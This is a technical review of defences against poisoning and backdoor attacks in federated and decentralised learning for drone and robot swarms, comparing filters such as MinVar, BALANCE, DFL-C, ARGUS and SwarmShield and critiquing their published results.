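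The hospital data are better evidence against filtering. With no attackers, the outlier filter lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.49. The lesions are hard to tell apart, so the model needs to learn fine distinctions that may appear only in some hospitals' images. But the trimmed mean reached 0.72, so the drop in F1 depends heavily on which rule is used.

FedSECA itself scored only 0.51 on the hospital data without an attack. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that it removes small gradients that matter for difficult distinctions. In the harbour example, eight of the ten drones barely change the weight for hull shapes, so the median size of that change is close to zero. FedSECA would therefore also cut the harbour drones' large values to almost nothing.

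This limit on individual values suppresses the harbour drones' contribution, but it also protects the model when attackers enlarge their updates. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, removing the limit raised FedSECA's F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. When attackers enlarged their updates, removing it lowered F1 from 0.72 to 0.17.

FedSECA scores further below a plain average as the data become more uneven. With five participants on CIFAR-10, the gap was about two points when the data were evenly distributed and seven points when they were uneven. Across all the attacks, FedSECA was much more reliable than the alternatives on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT. On the hospital data, its average score of 0.52 was practically the same as the next-best rule's 0.51.

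### When a plain average does better

If an attacker can only mislabel images, keeping its update may do less harm than removing honest updates along with it. Suppose one of the eight field drones mislabels its images, leaving seven honest drones over fields and two over the harbour. Let D be the distance between an honest field update and an honest harbour update. The correct result is the average of the nine honest updates, which lies 2/9 of the way from the field updates to the harbour updates. A filter that removes the attacker and both harbour drones leaves only the field updates, so its error is 2/9 of D, or about 0.22D. If the attacker's update is a distance A from the correct average, a plain average of all ten updates has an error of 0.1A. The plain average is more accurate when A is less than about 2.2D.

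*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, by Jie Peng, Qing Ling and two co-authors, develops this comparison into a theory. Its most important assumption is that poisoned gradients stay within some distance A of the honest average, which excludes attackers who write their own updates. The paper proves that this limit holds for mislabelled images in a simple one-layer classifier, and finds in experiments that it also holds in small neural networks.

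The theory also assumes that every honest gradient lies within a distance ξ of the honest average, so ξ is larger when the data are more uneven. If δ is the attackers' share, the lasting error is of order δ²A² for the plain average and δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean. When each honest participant has images of only one class, A and ξ are about the same size. Ignoring constant factors, the error is then 0.010ξ² for the plain average and 0.016ξ² for the trimmed mean if one participant in ten is an attacker, and 0.16ξ² and 4ξ² if four in ten are.

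The result reverses when data are evenly distributed, because ξ becomes small while a mislabelled update can still be far away. The experiments, which had one attacker among ten participants, followed this pattern. When each participant had a single class of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the plain average was the most accurate rule, although every rule did worse than training without an attack. With evenly distributed MNIST data and the one-layer classifier, the plain average was clearly the least accurate. With moderately uneven data, some of the robust rules did as well as the plain average or better.

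In January 2026 the same four researchers extended the work to swarms without a server in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Participants in these swarms average their neighbours' models using fixed weights. The weights give every participant the same total influence on the swarm, so one attacker among ten participants has a tenth of the influence however the network is arranged.

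The error of a robust rule depends on the share of attackers among the models that each participant compares. In one test network, nine honest participants form a chain and the attacker is linked to all of them. A participant at the end of the chain compares its own model, its neighbour's and the attacker's, so the attacker supplies one third of the models there, although it is only one tenth of the swarm. With very uneven data, the error of the weighted mean is of order (1/10)²ξ². For a broad class of robust rules, including the trimmed mean, the error can be at least of order (1/3)²ξ², which is about 11 times as large if the constants are equal.

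In another network, the attacker is the only connection between two groups of honest participants. An attacker that merely mislabels its images still passes on what it learned from its neighbours, so rejecting its models would cut the two groups off from each other. If one group had flown over fields and the other over a harbour, neither would learn from the other.

Peng and colleagues tested these networks with one attacker among ten participants, using MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When each participant had separate classes, the weighted mean was the best rule or among the best in every network. When the data was evenly distributed, most rules did equally well, but robust rules beat the weighted mean if the attacker was linked to every other participant.

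These results apply well to a drone whose crew has loaded the wrong list of labels, but less well to a captured drone, whose new owner does not have to follow the training procedure. In the harbour calculation, the error from filtering stays at 0.22D however far away the attacker's update is, while the error of the plain average grows without limit.

### MinVar lowers weights instead of rejecting

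Between keeping an update in full and rejecting it, a server can give it less weight. Xu and Shu (2024), in *Defending against model poisoning attack in federated learning*, propose a method called MinVar that chooses a weight hᵢ for each participant's gradient gᵢ. In every round, the server finds the weights that minimise

Σᵢ ‖hᵢgᵢ − m‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ²

where m is the mean of the weighted gradients hᵢgᵢ, and ‖·‖² is squared length. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The first term makes the weighted gradients as similar as possible. The second, whose strength is set by λ, prevents one participant from receiving all the weight. The server then applies the sum of the weighted gradients to the model.

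Suppose the eight field drones send gradients of length 1, the harbour drones send gradients of length 2, and all ten point in unrelated directions. With λ = 0, each weight is inversely proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Each field drone gets 11.8% of the weight and each harbour drone gets 2.9%, whereas a plain average would give every drone 10%. The model would still learn boats, but less than a third as fast as with a plain average. An attacker with a gradient of length 50 would have almost no influence.

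The formula favours short gradients, so with λ = 0, a participant that sent only zeros would receive all the weight and training would stop. A larger λ prevents this by making the weights more equal, but it also gives an attacker with a large gradient more influence.

Xu and Shu tested MinVar on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10 to 20 participants and uneven data. It kept accuracy near the levels reached without an attack, about 95% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10, and worked when almost half of the participants were attackers. Bulyan, which combines selection with a trimmed mean, lowered accuracy even when nobody attacked. Xu and Shu think it mistook honest participants with unusual data for attackers and removed them.

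MinVar was less effective when attackers shifted their updates by only one or two standard deviations, especially when attackers made up nearly half of the group. Xu and Shu consider this a minor concern because the system still trained well. But a careful attacker would choose small shifts, so the tests with large shifts provide little evidence about the most difficult case.

### The reply from defenders of filtering

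Defenders of filtering can answer that the filter in the harbour example is unnecessarily crude, and that clustering the updates first would let it compare the harbour drones with each other. But a group of two drones has no majority to compare an update against, and two captured drones sending similar updates would look like a legitimate group. Xu and Shu describe a related weakness in Mini-FL, which groups participants by information such as network address or time before filtering each group. If several attackers fall into the same group, the filter may keep most of them.

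A looser threshold would also keep the harbour drones, but in the example it would have to be about 10 instead of 3.5. For a filter that checks a single parameter, this would raise the shift that one attacker in ten can cause from about 0.35σ to 1σ, which is five times the honest signal of 0.2σ in the earlier example.

The swarm can also mix updates before filtering them. Karimireddy and colleagues average small random groups of updates, called buckets, and apply a robust rule to the averages, so an unusual honest update stands out less. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that the buckets may still, by chance, differ from one another as much as the original updates did. If each bucket holds two updates, two attackers among ten can also land in separate buckets and corrupt two of the five.

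*Fixing by Mixing* instead replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. If the swarm of ten is set to tolerate one attacker, each field drone's nine nearest updates include one from the harbour, which raises its value for the hull weight from 0 to 0.05. The median is then 0.05, and the model starts to learn boats. If the swarm is set to tolerate two attackers, each field drone averages only the eight field updates and the median is 0 again, so protection against any two attackers also removes the two harbour drones' influence on the hull weight.

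A defence called SwarmShield readmits drones after a waiting period, which limits the harm from a temporary false alarm. A drone that leaves the harbour and returns to the fields can contribute again, but one that stays over the harbour will probably fail the same test again.

Another option is to share only part of the model. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, argue that a single model cannot fit participants whose data follow different patterns. In their method, the participants jointly train the layers that extract features, and each keeps its own final layer. In their analysis, differences between participants cause no permanent error. But a field drone's final layer would still not have been trained on boats, so the drone could not name one if it later flew to the harbour.

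FUSE, a method by Sun and colleagues, offers a more direct solution using trusted images. It is for systems that enlarge the updates of participants with high losses so that the model performs more evenly across participants. Large honest updates are normal in such a system, so the server cannot identify an attack by an update's length alone. Instead, it uses 20 trusted images of each class to calculate the update that each class would produce, then checks whether a participant's update could be a mixture of these. An honest harbour drone's update should pass as a mixture of the updates for boats, cranes and other known objects.

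In tests with ten honest participants and four attackers per round, FUSE removed between 0% and 9.7% of the updates from honest participants with high losses. Under the worst attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 73.9% overall and 63.6% for the tenth of participants with the lowest accuracy. Both figures were about 30 points or more above FLTrust's.

FUSE assumes that objects of the same class look similar to every participant, an assumption that may not hold for drones at different heights or in fog. The trusted images must also include boats. On image tasks, FUSE checks only the model's final classification layers but averages the complete updates, so an attacker could poison the other layers while keeping the checked ones plausible.

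Defenders can also point out that the plain average collapsed under enlarged updates on all three FedSECA image sets. Limiting the length of updates is a possible compromise because it keeps every participant, but it is not enough if the attackers can still outweigh the honest participants within the limit. Centred clipping, a rule of this kind, lost nothing on any of the three sets when there was no attack. When the attackers enlarged their updates, it fell to 0.02 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on EuroSAT and 0.27 on FedISIC.

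## Whether participants can agree on an outlier without a server

The filters described so far mostly assume that one machine holds all the updates. In a swarm, there may be no such machine. Two honest drones that have received different updates can run the same filter and disagree about which update is the outlier. A swarm can elect a leader that filters for everyone, let each participant filter what its neighbours send, or record the updates in a shared ledger that enforces the filtering rule.

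### An elected leader filters for everyone

An elected leader, as in Swarm Learning or the drone defence SwarmShield, can run the same filter as a server. If the leader is honest and receives every update, the filter tolerates as many attackers as it would on a server.

If the leader is an attacker, the filter gives no protection. The leader can reject honest updates, skip the filter, or replace the shared model with its own in a single round. Changing leaders limits how long an attacker stays in charge, but it also gives every attacker a turn. If one member in ten is an attacker and the swarm picks a leader at random each round, there is an 88% chance that an attacker will lead at least one of the first 20 rounds.

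A zero-knowledge proof, like the one in Han and colleagues' filter, could show that the leader ran the filter correctly, but members would also need to confirm that the leader included their updates.

### Two attackers among four neighbours

Without a leader, each robot can filter the models it receives from neighbours in radio range. It doesn't have to trust any one machine, but it needs enough honest neighbours. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that under plain averaging, one attacker can harm robots beyond its own neighbours, because honest participants pass its changes on to their own neighbours each round.

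A filter helps only if honest models outnumber poisoned ones within the neighbourhood. Suppose a swarm has 20 participants, three of them attackers, and one honest member has two attackers among its four neighbours. This member scores each neighbour's model by how far the model has moved since the last round. The honest neighbours score 1.0 and 1.1, and both attackers score 6.0. The median of the four scores is 3.55 and the MAD is 2.45, so every robust z-score is about 0.7 in absolute value. The filter rejects none of the models, although attackers make up only 15% of the swarm.

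The member can restore an honest majority by including its own model. If its model scores 0.9, the median of the five is 1.1, the MAD is 0.2, and the attackers' robust z-scores are about 17. This works only if the honest models have similar scores. If one honest neighbour is flying over a harbour and scores 3.0 instead of 1.0, the median rises to 3.0 and the MAD to 2.1. The attackers' robust z-scores then fall to about 1, and both attackers pass the outlier test.

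Neighbourhoods with at least two attackers are fairly common. If every participant has four neighbours and the three attackers are at random positions, each honest member has a 9.7% chance of having such a neighbourhood, and on average 1.6 of the 17 honest members do. If the attackers choose their positions, their 12 links in total are enough to put two attackers next to each of six honest members.

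Median and trimmed mean can also fail when most neighbours are honest. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 participants, four of them malicious. Each participant had ten neighbours, and most of its images came from a single class. With the trimmed mean, the highest error rate among honest participants was 11% without an attack and 81% under an attack designed against that rule. With the median, it rose from 14% to 45% when attackers altered the features in their training data.

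Attackers outnumbering honest neighbours is unlikely to explain these failures, because an honest participant had on average at most 2.5 attackers among its ten neighbours. Each participant using the trimmed mean even knew what share of its neighbours was malicious, which a real drone would not know.

### A participant's own model as the reference

Fang and colleagues propose a filter called BALANCE that doesn't need a median. Each participant trains its own model and compares the neighbours' models with it. In round t of T, participant i accepts neighbour j's model if

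‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ ≤ γ e^(−κt/T) ‖wᵢ‖

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two models' parameters after local training. The setting γ determines how much difference the participant accepts at first, and κ determines how quickly the limit tightens. In the tests, γ was 0.3 and κ was 1, so the limit fell from 30% of the length of the participant's own model to 11%. The participant averages the models it accepts, then averages the result with its own.

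Attackers cannot outvote this reference, however many surround a participant. If all four neighbours send wildly different models, the participant can reject them all and continue alone. Attackers can still influence its model by sending models within the limit. In the neighbourhood with two attackers, suppose both honest neighbours match the participant's own model and both attackers send the most extreme model it will accept. The participant's model then shifts by 7.5% of its length in the first round and 2.8% in the last. The error bound that Fang and colleagues prove also contains a term proportional to γ that further training does not remove.

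The own-model test can also reject honest participants whose data differ. A harbour drone and a field drone may each reject the other's model as too distant, so neither would learn from the other. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that data are evenly distributed. It also assumes that honest participants remain connected to one another after the attackers and their links are removed. Either assumption could fail for drones spread over different terrain.

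Testing a neighbour's model on local images doesn't necessarily help. UBAR, the defence from the 2020 paper on decentralised gradient descent, first selects the neighbours whose models are closest to the participant's own. According to Fang and colleagues, it then keeps only those whose models have a lower loss on local images than the participant's model. A harbour drone's model will probably do worse on pictures of fields than a field drone's own model, so the field drone would reject a model that could help it recognise boats.

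Clipping is gentler than removing outliers because it keeps every neighbour. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) describes a method in which each participant measures the difference between its own model and each neighbour's, and shortens any difference that exceeds a limit. If honest participants already agree, attackers cannot drive them apart in that step. But if the network is poorly connected and contains attackers, the paper's theorem doesn't guarantee that honest participants will move closer together.

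*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) ties the weight of attackers a swarm can tolerate to its network's algebraic connectivity, which is low when only a few links join the network's parts. Two groups of drones connected by one radio link can tolerate much less attacker weight than the same drones flying close together. Swarms therefore have no universal limit like the median's breakdown point of one-half.

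### Different updates for different neighbours

A server receives one update from each participant, but without a server, a participant can send a different update to each neighbour, which computer scientists call equivocation. Suppose an attacker raises a parameter by 2σ in the model it sends to one neighbour and lowers it by 2σ in the model it sends to another. Both models pass a 3σ filter. If each neighbour averages five models including its own, the parameter rises by 0.4σ for one and falls by 0.4σ for the other, so the attack pushes them 0.8σ apart in one round.

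If a participant sends different versions of its update to two neighbours, neither can detect this alone, because each sees only one version. According to *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026), the danger in a joint mission is that participants with different models may classify the same target differently.

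Their system, DFL-C, makes the members agree on one set of updates before anyone combines them. In a swarm of ten with at most three attackers, it works as follows:

1. Each member sends its update to all the others.
2. Every member that receives an update repeats it to the whole swarm.
3. When a member has received the same version from seven members, it announces that it is ready to accept that version.
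4. The members vote on which updates to include, and the result is a common set of at least seven.
5. Each member applies the same aggregation rule to that set and gets the same model.

Step 3 prevents the swarm from accepting two versions. Any two groups of seven among ten members share at least four, and at least one of those four is honest. An honest member repeats only one version, so two different versions cannot both reach seven. In general, the swarm needs at least 3F + 1 members to tolerate F attackers. A swarm of ten can therefore tolerate three attackers, one fewer than a median can tolerate with an honest leader. The common set contains at least four honest updates and at most three poisoned ones, so a median still works.

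The method requires that every pair of members can eventually exchange messages, possibly after long delays. It can also leave out up to three honest updates that arrive late. If the two harbour drones have the weakest radio links, their updates may be among those missing, even if no filter would reject them. Li and colleagues tested DFL-C with 4 to 13 nodes. They report that it was more accurate than BALANCE under inconsistent sending and mislabelled images, with a larger advantage when the data was more uneven.

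An attacker can send the same poisoned update to every participant, so an update can be harmful even when they all agree on it. DFL-C therefore gives more weight to updates that resemble the others and remain stable from round to round. A drone that has just flown from forest to port could lose weight under this rule, because its updates may differ both from the others and from its own earlier ones.

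### A shared ledger enforces the rule

A blockchain can also give every participant the same list of updates. Participants submit their updates to its ledger, and a smart contract filters and combines them. A smart contract is a program that every machine keeping the ledger runs in the same way. Participants don't have to trust any single machine, but enough of the machines keeping the ledger must be honest.

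*Fantastyc* (2024), a design with several servers, compares filtering updates before and after they are recorded in the ledger. If each server filters the updates it has received and records only the result, delays and lost messages can give the servers different sets to filter. If the servers instead wait until a fixed number of updates are in the ledger, they all filter the same set. A participant then accepts a new model only after f + 1 servers have voted for it, where f is the largest number of dishonest servers the system must tolerate. At least one of those votes must therefore come from an honest server.

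A ledger stops an attacker from getting two versions of an update accepted, but it does not by itself block a single, carefully poisoned version, because the servers in *Fantastyc* still cannot verify whether an update came from genuine training.

*Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues, 2024) builds on Flow-FL, an earlier system in which robots share a model through a common database. Flow-FL cannot resolve the conflict if a robot sends different models to different peers. Pacheco and colleagues replaced the database with an Ethereum blockchain that every robot helped to maintain, and tested it with 15 simulated robots.

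The robots moved around a 5 by 5 metre arena and could communicate over at most 2.5 metres. They learned to predict one another's paths, not to recognise objects. Every 100 seconds, each robot trained the latest shared model on its own data and submitted the result. The contract combined the models whenever seven had arrived.

Without a filter, one faulty robot stopped the model from converging. It sent random weights between −0.5 and 0.5, as a robot with a damaged sensor might. Pacheco and colleagues conclude that Flow-FL has the same weakness, although they ran the test on their ledger version.

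Their remedy begins with an outlier filter with a fixed limit. The contract calculates the average absolute difference between a submitted model's weights and the last shared model's, and rejects the submission if the result exceeds 0.05. Honest robots' models typically differed by 0.01. The random weights should differ by at least 0.25 on average, so the filter easily catches them. With the filter, the final loss hardly changed as the number of faulty robots rose to seven. But the swarm completed fewer rounds because it took longer to collect seven acceptable models.

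The second protection is a deposit. Each robot starts with 21 tokens and deposits five to submit a model. A robot whose model is rejected loses its deposit, so after four rejections it can no longer take part. The contract ranks the seven accepted models by how close each one's distance from the shared model is to the median. It then moves tokens from the two lowest-ranked robots to the other five, with larger payments and penalties for robots that report more data.

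This ranking protected honest robots' tokens against up to three malicious robots. With four, it sometimes failed, and with five or more, the malicious robots usually gained tokens. Four attackers are only 27% of the 15 robots, but they can make up a majority of the first seven submissions. If those submissions come from random robots, this happens in 2.6% of rounds with four attackers and 10% with five. Attackers that skip training could submit earlier and have a majority more often. A ledger can have the same problem as a small neighbourhood, because each decision depends on only part of the swarm.

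The attack was also fairly mild, because the malicious robots returned the last shared model unchanged, which slows training but doesn't steer it. An attacker could instead change every weight by 0.05 and remain within the limit. If it were one of seven robots with equal amounts of data, it would move each shared weight by about 0.007 per round, not much less than the 0.01 by which an honest robot's model typically differs. The attacker might eventually lose its tokens through the ranking, but the contract would already have included its models.

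Pacheco and colleagues also tested robots that collected no data and guessed the next shared model from recent changes. These robots gained more tokens than the honest ones, especially when there were at least three. They could save up tokens and later use them to manipulate the model. The contract also penalises two of every seven accepted models even when nobody is attacking, so an honest robot with consistently unusual data could lose its place after about seven rounds.

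Storage would be another problem for object recognition. Each submission added about 16.7 KB to the ledger for a model with only 2,848 weights. If storage grows in proportion to the model, one with a million parameters would need about 5.9 MB per submission. Fifteen robots submitting every 100 seconds would fill the 16 GB memory card these robots normally carry in about five hours.

### Where the attackers sit in the network

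When a server combines all the updates, every participant is one step from every other, so it doesn't matter which ones an attacker captures. When drones exchange updates only with their neighbours, a captured drone with many links can reach more of the swarm, and one that connects two groups can influence both.

In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) tested whether attackers' positions in the network matter. They used 60 participants and three attackers, who planted a backdoor in models that recognise handwritten digits. While the models were between 90% and 93% accurate, the backdoor generally succeeded about twice as often with well-connected attackers as with randomly chosen ones. Once accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor was highly successful wherever the attackers were. Being well connected therefore mainly made the attack faster, which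 matters if a swarm stops training early.

When 10% of participants were attackers, the backdoor still succeeded every time against a trimmed mean that removed the highest and lowest value from each neighbourhood. Syros and colleagues had more success with clipping, which limited neighbours' updates to a length of 0.1 and the participant's own update to a length of 1. After 200 rounds, the backdoor no longer worked and accuracy was 96%. They left testing this defence against attackers who know about it to future work.

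In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) look for the set of attacker positions that does the most damage. They calculate how much weight attackers' models carry in honest models over all of training. If a drone gives its neighbour a weight of 0.2, and that neighbour gives an attacker a weight of 0.2, the attacker has a weight of 0.04 in the first drone's model after two rounds. They score each set of positions by adding up the weights of all such paths over all rounds, which doesn't require training a model.

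Gabrielli and Tolomei tested the method with 50 participants, five of them attackers, over 30 rounds on evenly distributed handwritten-digit data. Participants used plain averaging. The table compares random positions with those chosen by the more thorough of their two search methods, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy loss, random | Accuracy loss, chosen | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, chosen |
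|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense core with sparse edges | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| A few highly connected hubs | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Links between nearby participants | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |
| Ring of tightly linked groups | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 44.0% |

The third network most resembles a group of drones with limited radio range. Position mattered there, but less than in networks with a core or hubs. Spreading a swarm's links evenly may therefore reduce how much an attacker gains by choosing which drones to capture.

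Filtering did not remove this advantage. Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE with 20 participants and four attackers, first placing the attackers where BALANCE's original evaluation had put them. Moving them to better positions raised the backdoor's success rate from 39.2% to 99.8% in a random network and from 16.0% to 82.4% in a ring.

These figures probably understate how well BALANCE can work, because the settings were much looser than those Fang and colleagues used. The limit started at 150% of the participant's own model length instead of 30%, and ended at 91% instead of 11%. For about the first four-fifths of training, the filter would have accepted a model of all zeros. Neighbours also had three-quarters of the weight instead of half. The comparison between positions is still fair, since both used the same settings, and it shows that a good result against badly placed attackers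 can be misleading.

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the whole network and that the links don't change. Planning in advance would be harder if the drones were moving, although an attacker who controls a captured drone might be able to fly it to a better position. Syros and colleagues found that attackers who could see only 20% of the network still planted a backdoor. Some new defences still assume that attackers are placed at random. In *FedSharp* (2026), participants form a ring, and each stores the latest models from a fixed number of predecessors. If a participant stores four models and the four drones before it are all attackers, it has no honest model to compare.

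### Neighbours that compare suspected backdoors

Several drones that receive models from the same sender can compare what they find, which a lone participant cannot do. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) uses these comparisons in a backdoor detector called ARGUS. It examines how a model behaves on images, so it can catch a backdoor even when the update is close to the other updates.

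When a drone receives a neighbour's model, it searches for a small patch that makes the model give the same label to many different images. If it finds one that works often enough, it asks the sender's other neighbours whether they have found a similar patch. The drone rejects the model only if a set number of them, κ, have done so. After repeated rejections, it permanently excludes the sender.

Comparing the patches that neighbours find helps distinguish a backdoor from the effects of uneven data. A model trained mostly on boats may label too many things as boats, and a neighbour checking it for a backdoor can find a patch that seems to cause this. But another neighbour with different images will usually find a different patch. If the model has a backdoor, both neighbours tend to find the attacker's pattern.

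Biswas and colleagues tested ARGUS with 16 participants, two of them attackers. Each participant had three neighbours. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean images, then the backdoor's success rate. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The last row shows an ideal defence that is given the attackers' identities.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, very uneven | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
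| None | 35.3% / 78.0% | 69.4% / 99.8% | 28.3% / 46.9% |
| Clipping by Syros and colleagues | 31.0% / 29.3% | 68.0% / 57.7% | 20.0% / 9.4% |
| m-Krum among neighbours | 41.5% / 17.8% | 73.2% / 0.0% | 37.3% / 0.0% |
| ARGUS | 45.6% / 6.9% | 72.8% / 0.0% | 43.3% / 0.0% |
| Ideal defence | 48.4% / 0.1% | 73.5% / 0.0% | 48.2% / 0.0% |

ARGUS came closest to the ideal defence on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, while m-Krum did equally well against the backdoor on two of the datasets. Biswas and colleagues attribute m-Krum's result to the attackers ignoring incoming models to preserve the backdoor, which made their models drift away from the rest. An attacker whose model stayed closer to the others would be harder for m-Krum to find. The clipping defence did much worse than in its designers' tests, and Biswas and colleagues note that it depends heavily on limits that are hard to choose.

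The comparison between neighbours was essential. When each participant acted only on its own suspicions, the backdoor almost disappeared, but participants rejected 82% of all updates on the very uneven CIFAR-10 data, and accuracy was 13 points lower than with the ideal defence. When they also consulted their neighbours, they rejected 14%, close to the 12.5% of participants who were attackers.

ARGUS still needs every participant to have at least κ + 1 honest neighbours, because attackers can protect one another by denying that they found a patch. Attackers can also try to frame an honest participant by confirming a false alarm. To rule this out, κ must be larger than the number of attackers among that participant's neighbours. If two of a participant's four neighbours are attackers, κ must be at least 3, so the participant would need four honest neighbours but has only two. The attackers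 in the main tests tried to frame others with random patches, which rarely match by chance, so a more careful attempt could be more successful.

The detector is also designed to find only small patches added to an image. Biswas and colleagues leave backdoors triggered by something that occurs naturally in a scene as an open problem for networks without a server.

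## How much accuracy remains after filtering

Judging a filter requires four accuracy figures, measured with and without the filter, both when every participant is honest and under attack. Suppose plain averaging reaches 90% with honest participants and 40% under attack, while the filtered model reaches 87% and 84%. The attack lowers an unprotected swarm's accuracy by 50 points, and the filter restores 44 of them. The residual loss is the gap between the unfiltered model without an attack and the filtered model under attack, which is 6 points here. The filter itself accounts for 3 of those points, because it lowers accuracy from 90% to 87% even when nobody attacks.

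Measuring accuracy with and without the filter, both in an honest swarm and under attack, gives four figures, and experimenters often leave out at least one. Without the filtered figure for an honest swarm, readers can't tell how much accuracy is lost when the filter wrongly rejects honest gradients. If the unfiltered figure under attack is missing, high accuracy after filtering may only mean that the attack was weak.

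Even a perfect filter may not restore full accuracy, because removing an attacker also removes whatever the model could have learned from that participant's images. In a swarm of three, that is a third of the data. For the same reason, a filtered model under attack should not be much more accurate than a model trained by the honest participants alone. In the published results for SwarmShield, a defence built for swarms, the filtered model is much more accurate.

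### How SwarmShield turns distance into trust

Justine, Manamohan and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmShield*, describe a filter for the Swarm Learning software, in which an elected leader combines the updates. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the company behind that software, supported the experiments. Each round has six steps:

1. Every participant trains on its own data and extracts the parameters of a few chosen layers. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, these are the final layers.
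2. The participants elect a leader by vote, using past trust scores stored on a blockchain. Nobody may vote for itself.
3. The leader compresses the parameters by principal component analysis, which keeps the few directions in which participants differ most.
4. It groups the compressed updates with k-means clustering, which places each one in the group with the nearest centre.
5. It updates every participant's trust score according to the distance from the centre of the main group.
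6. It excludes participants whose trust is below a threshold and averages the others' models, weighted by trust.

In a swarm of three participants, compressing the updates to two components preserves all the distances between them, because three updates always lie in a single plane. The weights in step 6 ignore image counts, so an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating its own count.

The trust score is

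T′ = (1 − α)T + α(1 − d/d_max) − λκ

where T is the previous score, d is the participant's distance from the main group's centre, and d_max is the largest such distance in the round. The setting α controls how quickly old trust fades. The last term is a penalty for tampering. Each participant publishes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of its parameters, and κ is 1 if the parameters that arrive don't match it and 0 if they do. The setting λ determines the size of the penalty.

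Dividing by d_max means that the most distant participant gains no new trust, even if all the participants are honest and their updates are almost identical. If the same harbour drone is the most distant every round and α is 0.2, its trust falls from 1 to 0.11 in ten rounds.

The leader also calculates an outlier score from distance, angle and group size, but doesn't use it in the trust formula or the threshold. The score would be a poor guide anyway, because an attacker alone in its group sits exactly at the group's centre and so has an outlier score of zero.

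The threshold is the mean trust score minus β standard deviations, so a smaller β makes the filter stricter. Justine and colleagues chose β by experiment. The earlier bound on z-scores applies here because the rule uses the mean and standard deviation. With three participants, no score can be more than 1.15 sample standard deviations from the mean, so the filter excludes nobody if β is larger than that.

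For example, if three participants have trust scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.52. The threshold is 0.08 if β = 1, which excludes the third participant, but −0.18 if β = 1.5, which excludes no one. A participant with zero trust has no weight in the average anyway, so trust weighting can still protect the swarm. But trust falls gradually, and with α = 0.2, an attacker that starts with a score of 1 still has 0.8 after its first bad round. If β is too large to exclude it and the two honest participants keep scores near 1, the attacker has 29% of the weight, not much less than its original third, so one enormous update could still ruin the model.

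### A 13-point gain against attacks that did little harm

Justine and colleagues tested SwarmShield on three networked computers, one of which was the attacker. The attacker altered its training data in one of four ways, then trained as usual. Label flipping gave some images the wrong class, and the noise attack added strong random static to images. The other two attacks used the model's gradient to calculate small pixel changes meant to cause mistakes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. The attacker never wrote its own update in these tests, although plain averaging is most vulnerable to that kind of attack.

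The results for CIFAR-10, in per cent, were:

| | No attack | Label flipping | Noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SwarmShield | 58.6 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| With SwarmShield | 58.0 | 71.5 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |

The paper's headline figure is a 24.8% relative improvement under attack, averaged over classes and attacks. This corresponds to 12 to 14 percentage points.

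Without SwarmShield, the attacks did almost no damage. The largest loss was 1.3 points, and accuracy under label flipping was slightly higher than without an attack. These differences may be overstated, because the reported averages don't match the per-class accuracies in the same table. Recalculating the averages from the ten classes gives 58.1% without an attack and 57.8% or 57.9% under each of the four attacks, a loss of at most 0.3 points.

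A filter cannot recover 13 points of accuracy after an attack that lowered it by one point or less. Even if SwarmShield had identified the attacker perfectly, only two honest participants would have remained, with less data than the three honest participants who reached just 58.0% with the same defence. Something else must have differed between the runs, such as the length of training or another setting. In a later series of tests with no attackers, SwarmShield reached about 83.7%, so training conditions can affect accuracy far more than these attacks did.

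Justine and colleagues also compare SwarmShield's scores with published results for other defences. Most of those results come from different networks trained in one place, so this comparison cannot show what caused the gain either. Repeating every test in the table with identical settings and several random starting points would show how much of the gain, if any, comes from the filter.

### Ten clients and a growing share of attackers

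A second experiment had ten clients, three of them malicious, and used ResNet-18, a smaller network. Justine and colleagues switched off parts of SwarmShield to measure what each contributed. This table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy after 50 rounds for five of the nine versions:

| Version | Noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 78.8% | 74.1% | 75.7% |
| Hash check only | 79.0% | 68.5% | 76.3% |
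| Trust scores only | 80.1% | 71.3% | 78.7% |
| SwarmShield without clustering | 78.3% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Full SwarmShield | 80.9% | 76.5% | 78.4% |

The full system scored 2.1 to 2.6 points higher than plain averaging, a much more plausible gain than 13 points. The results in the second row should match plain averaging, because a hash check only detects parameters changed after the participant published the hash, and none of these attacks change them at that stage. Yet under FGSM they are 5.6 points lower. If unexplained differences between runs can be that large, one run per version cannot establish a gain of two points. The full system did beat plain averaging under all three attacks, which is mildly encouraging.

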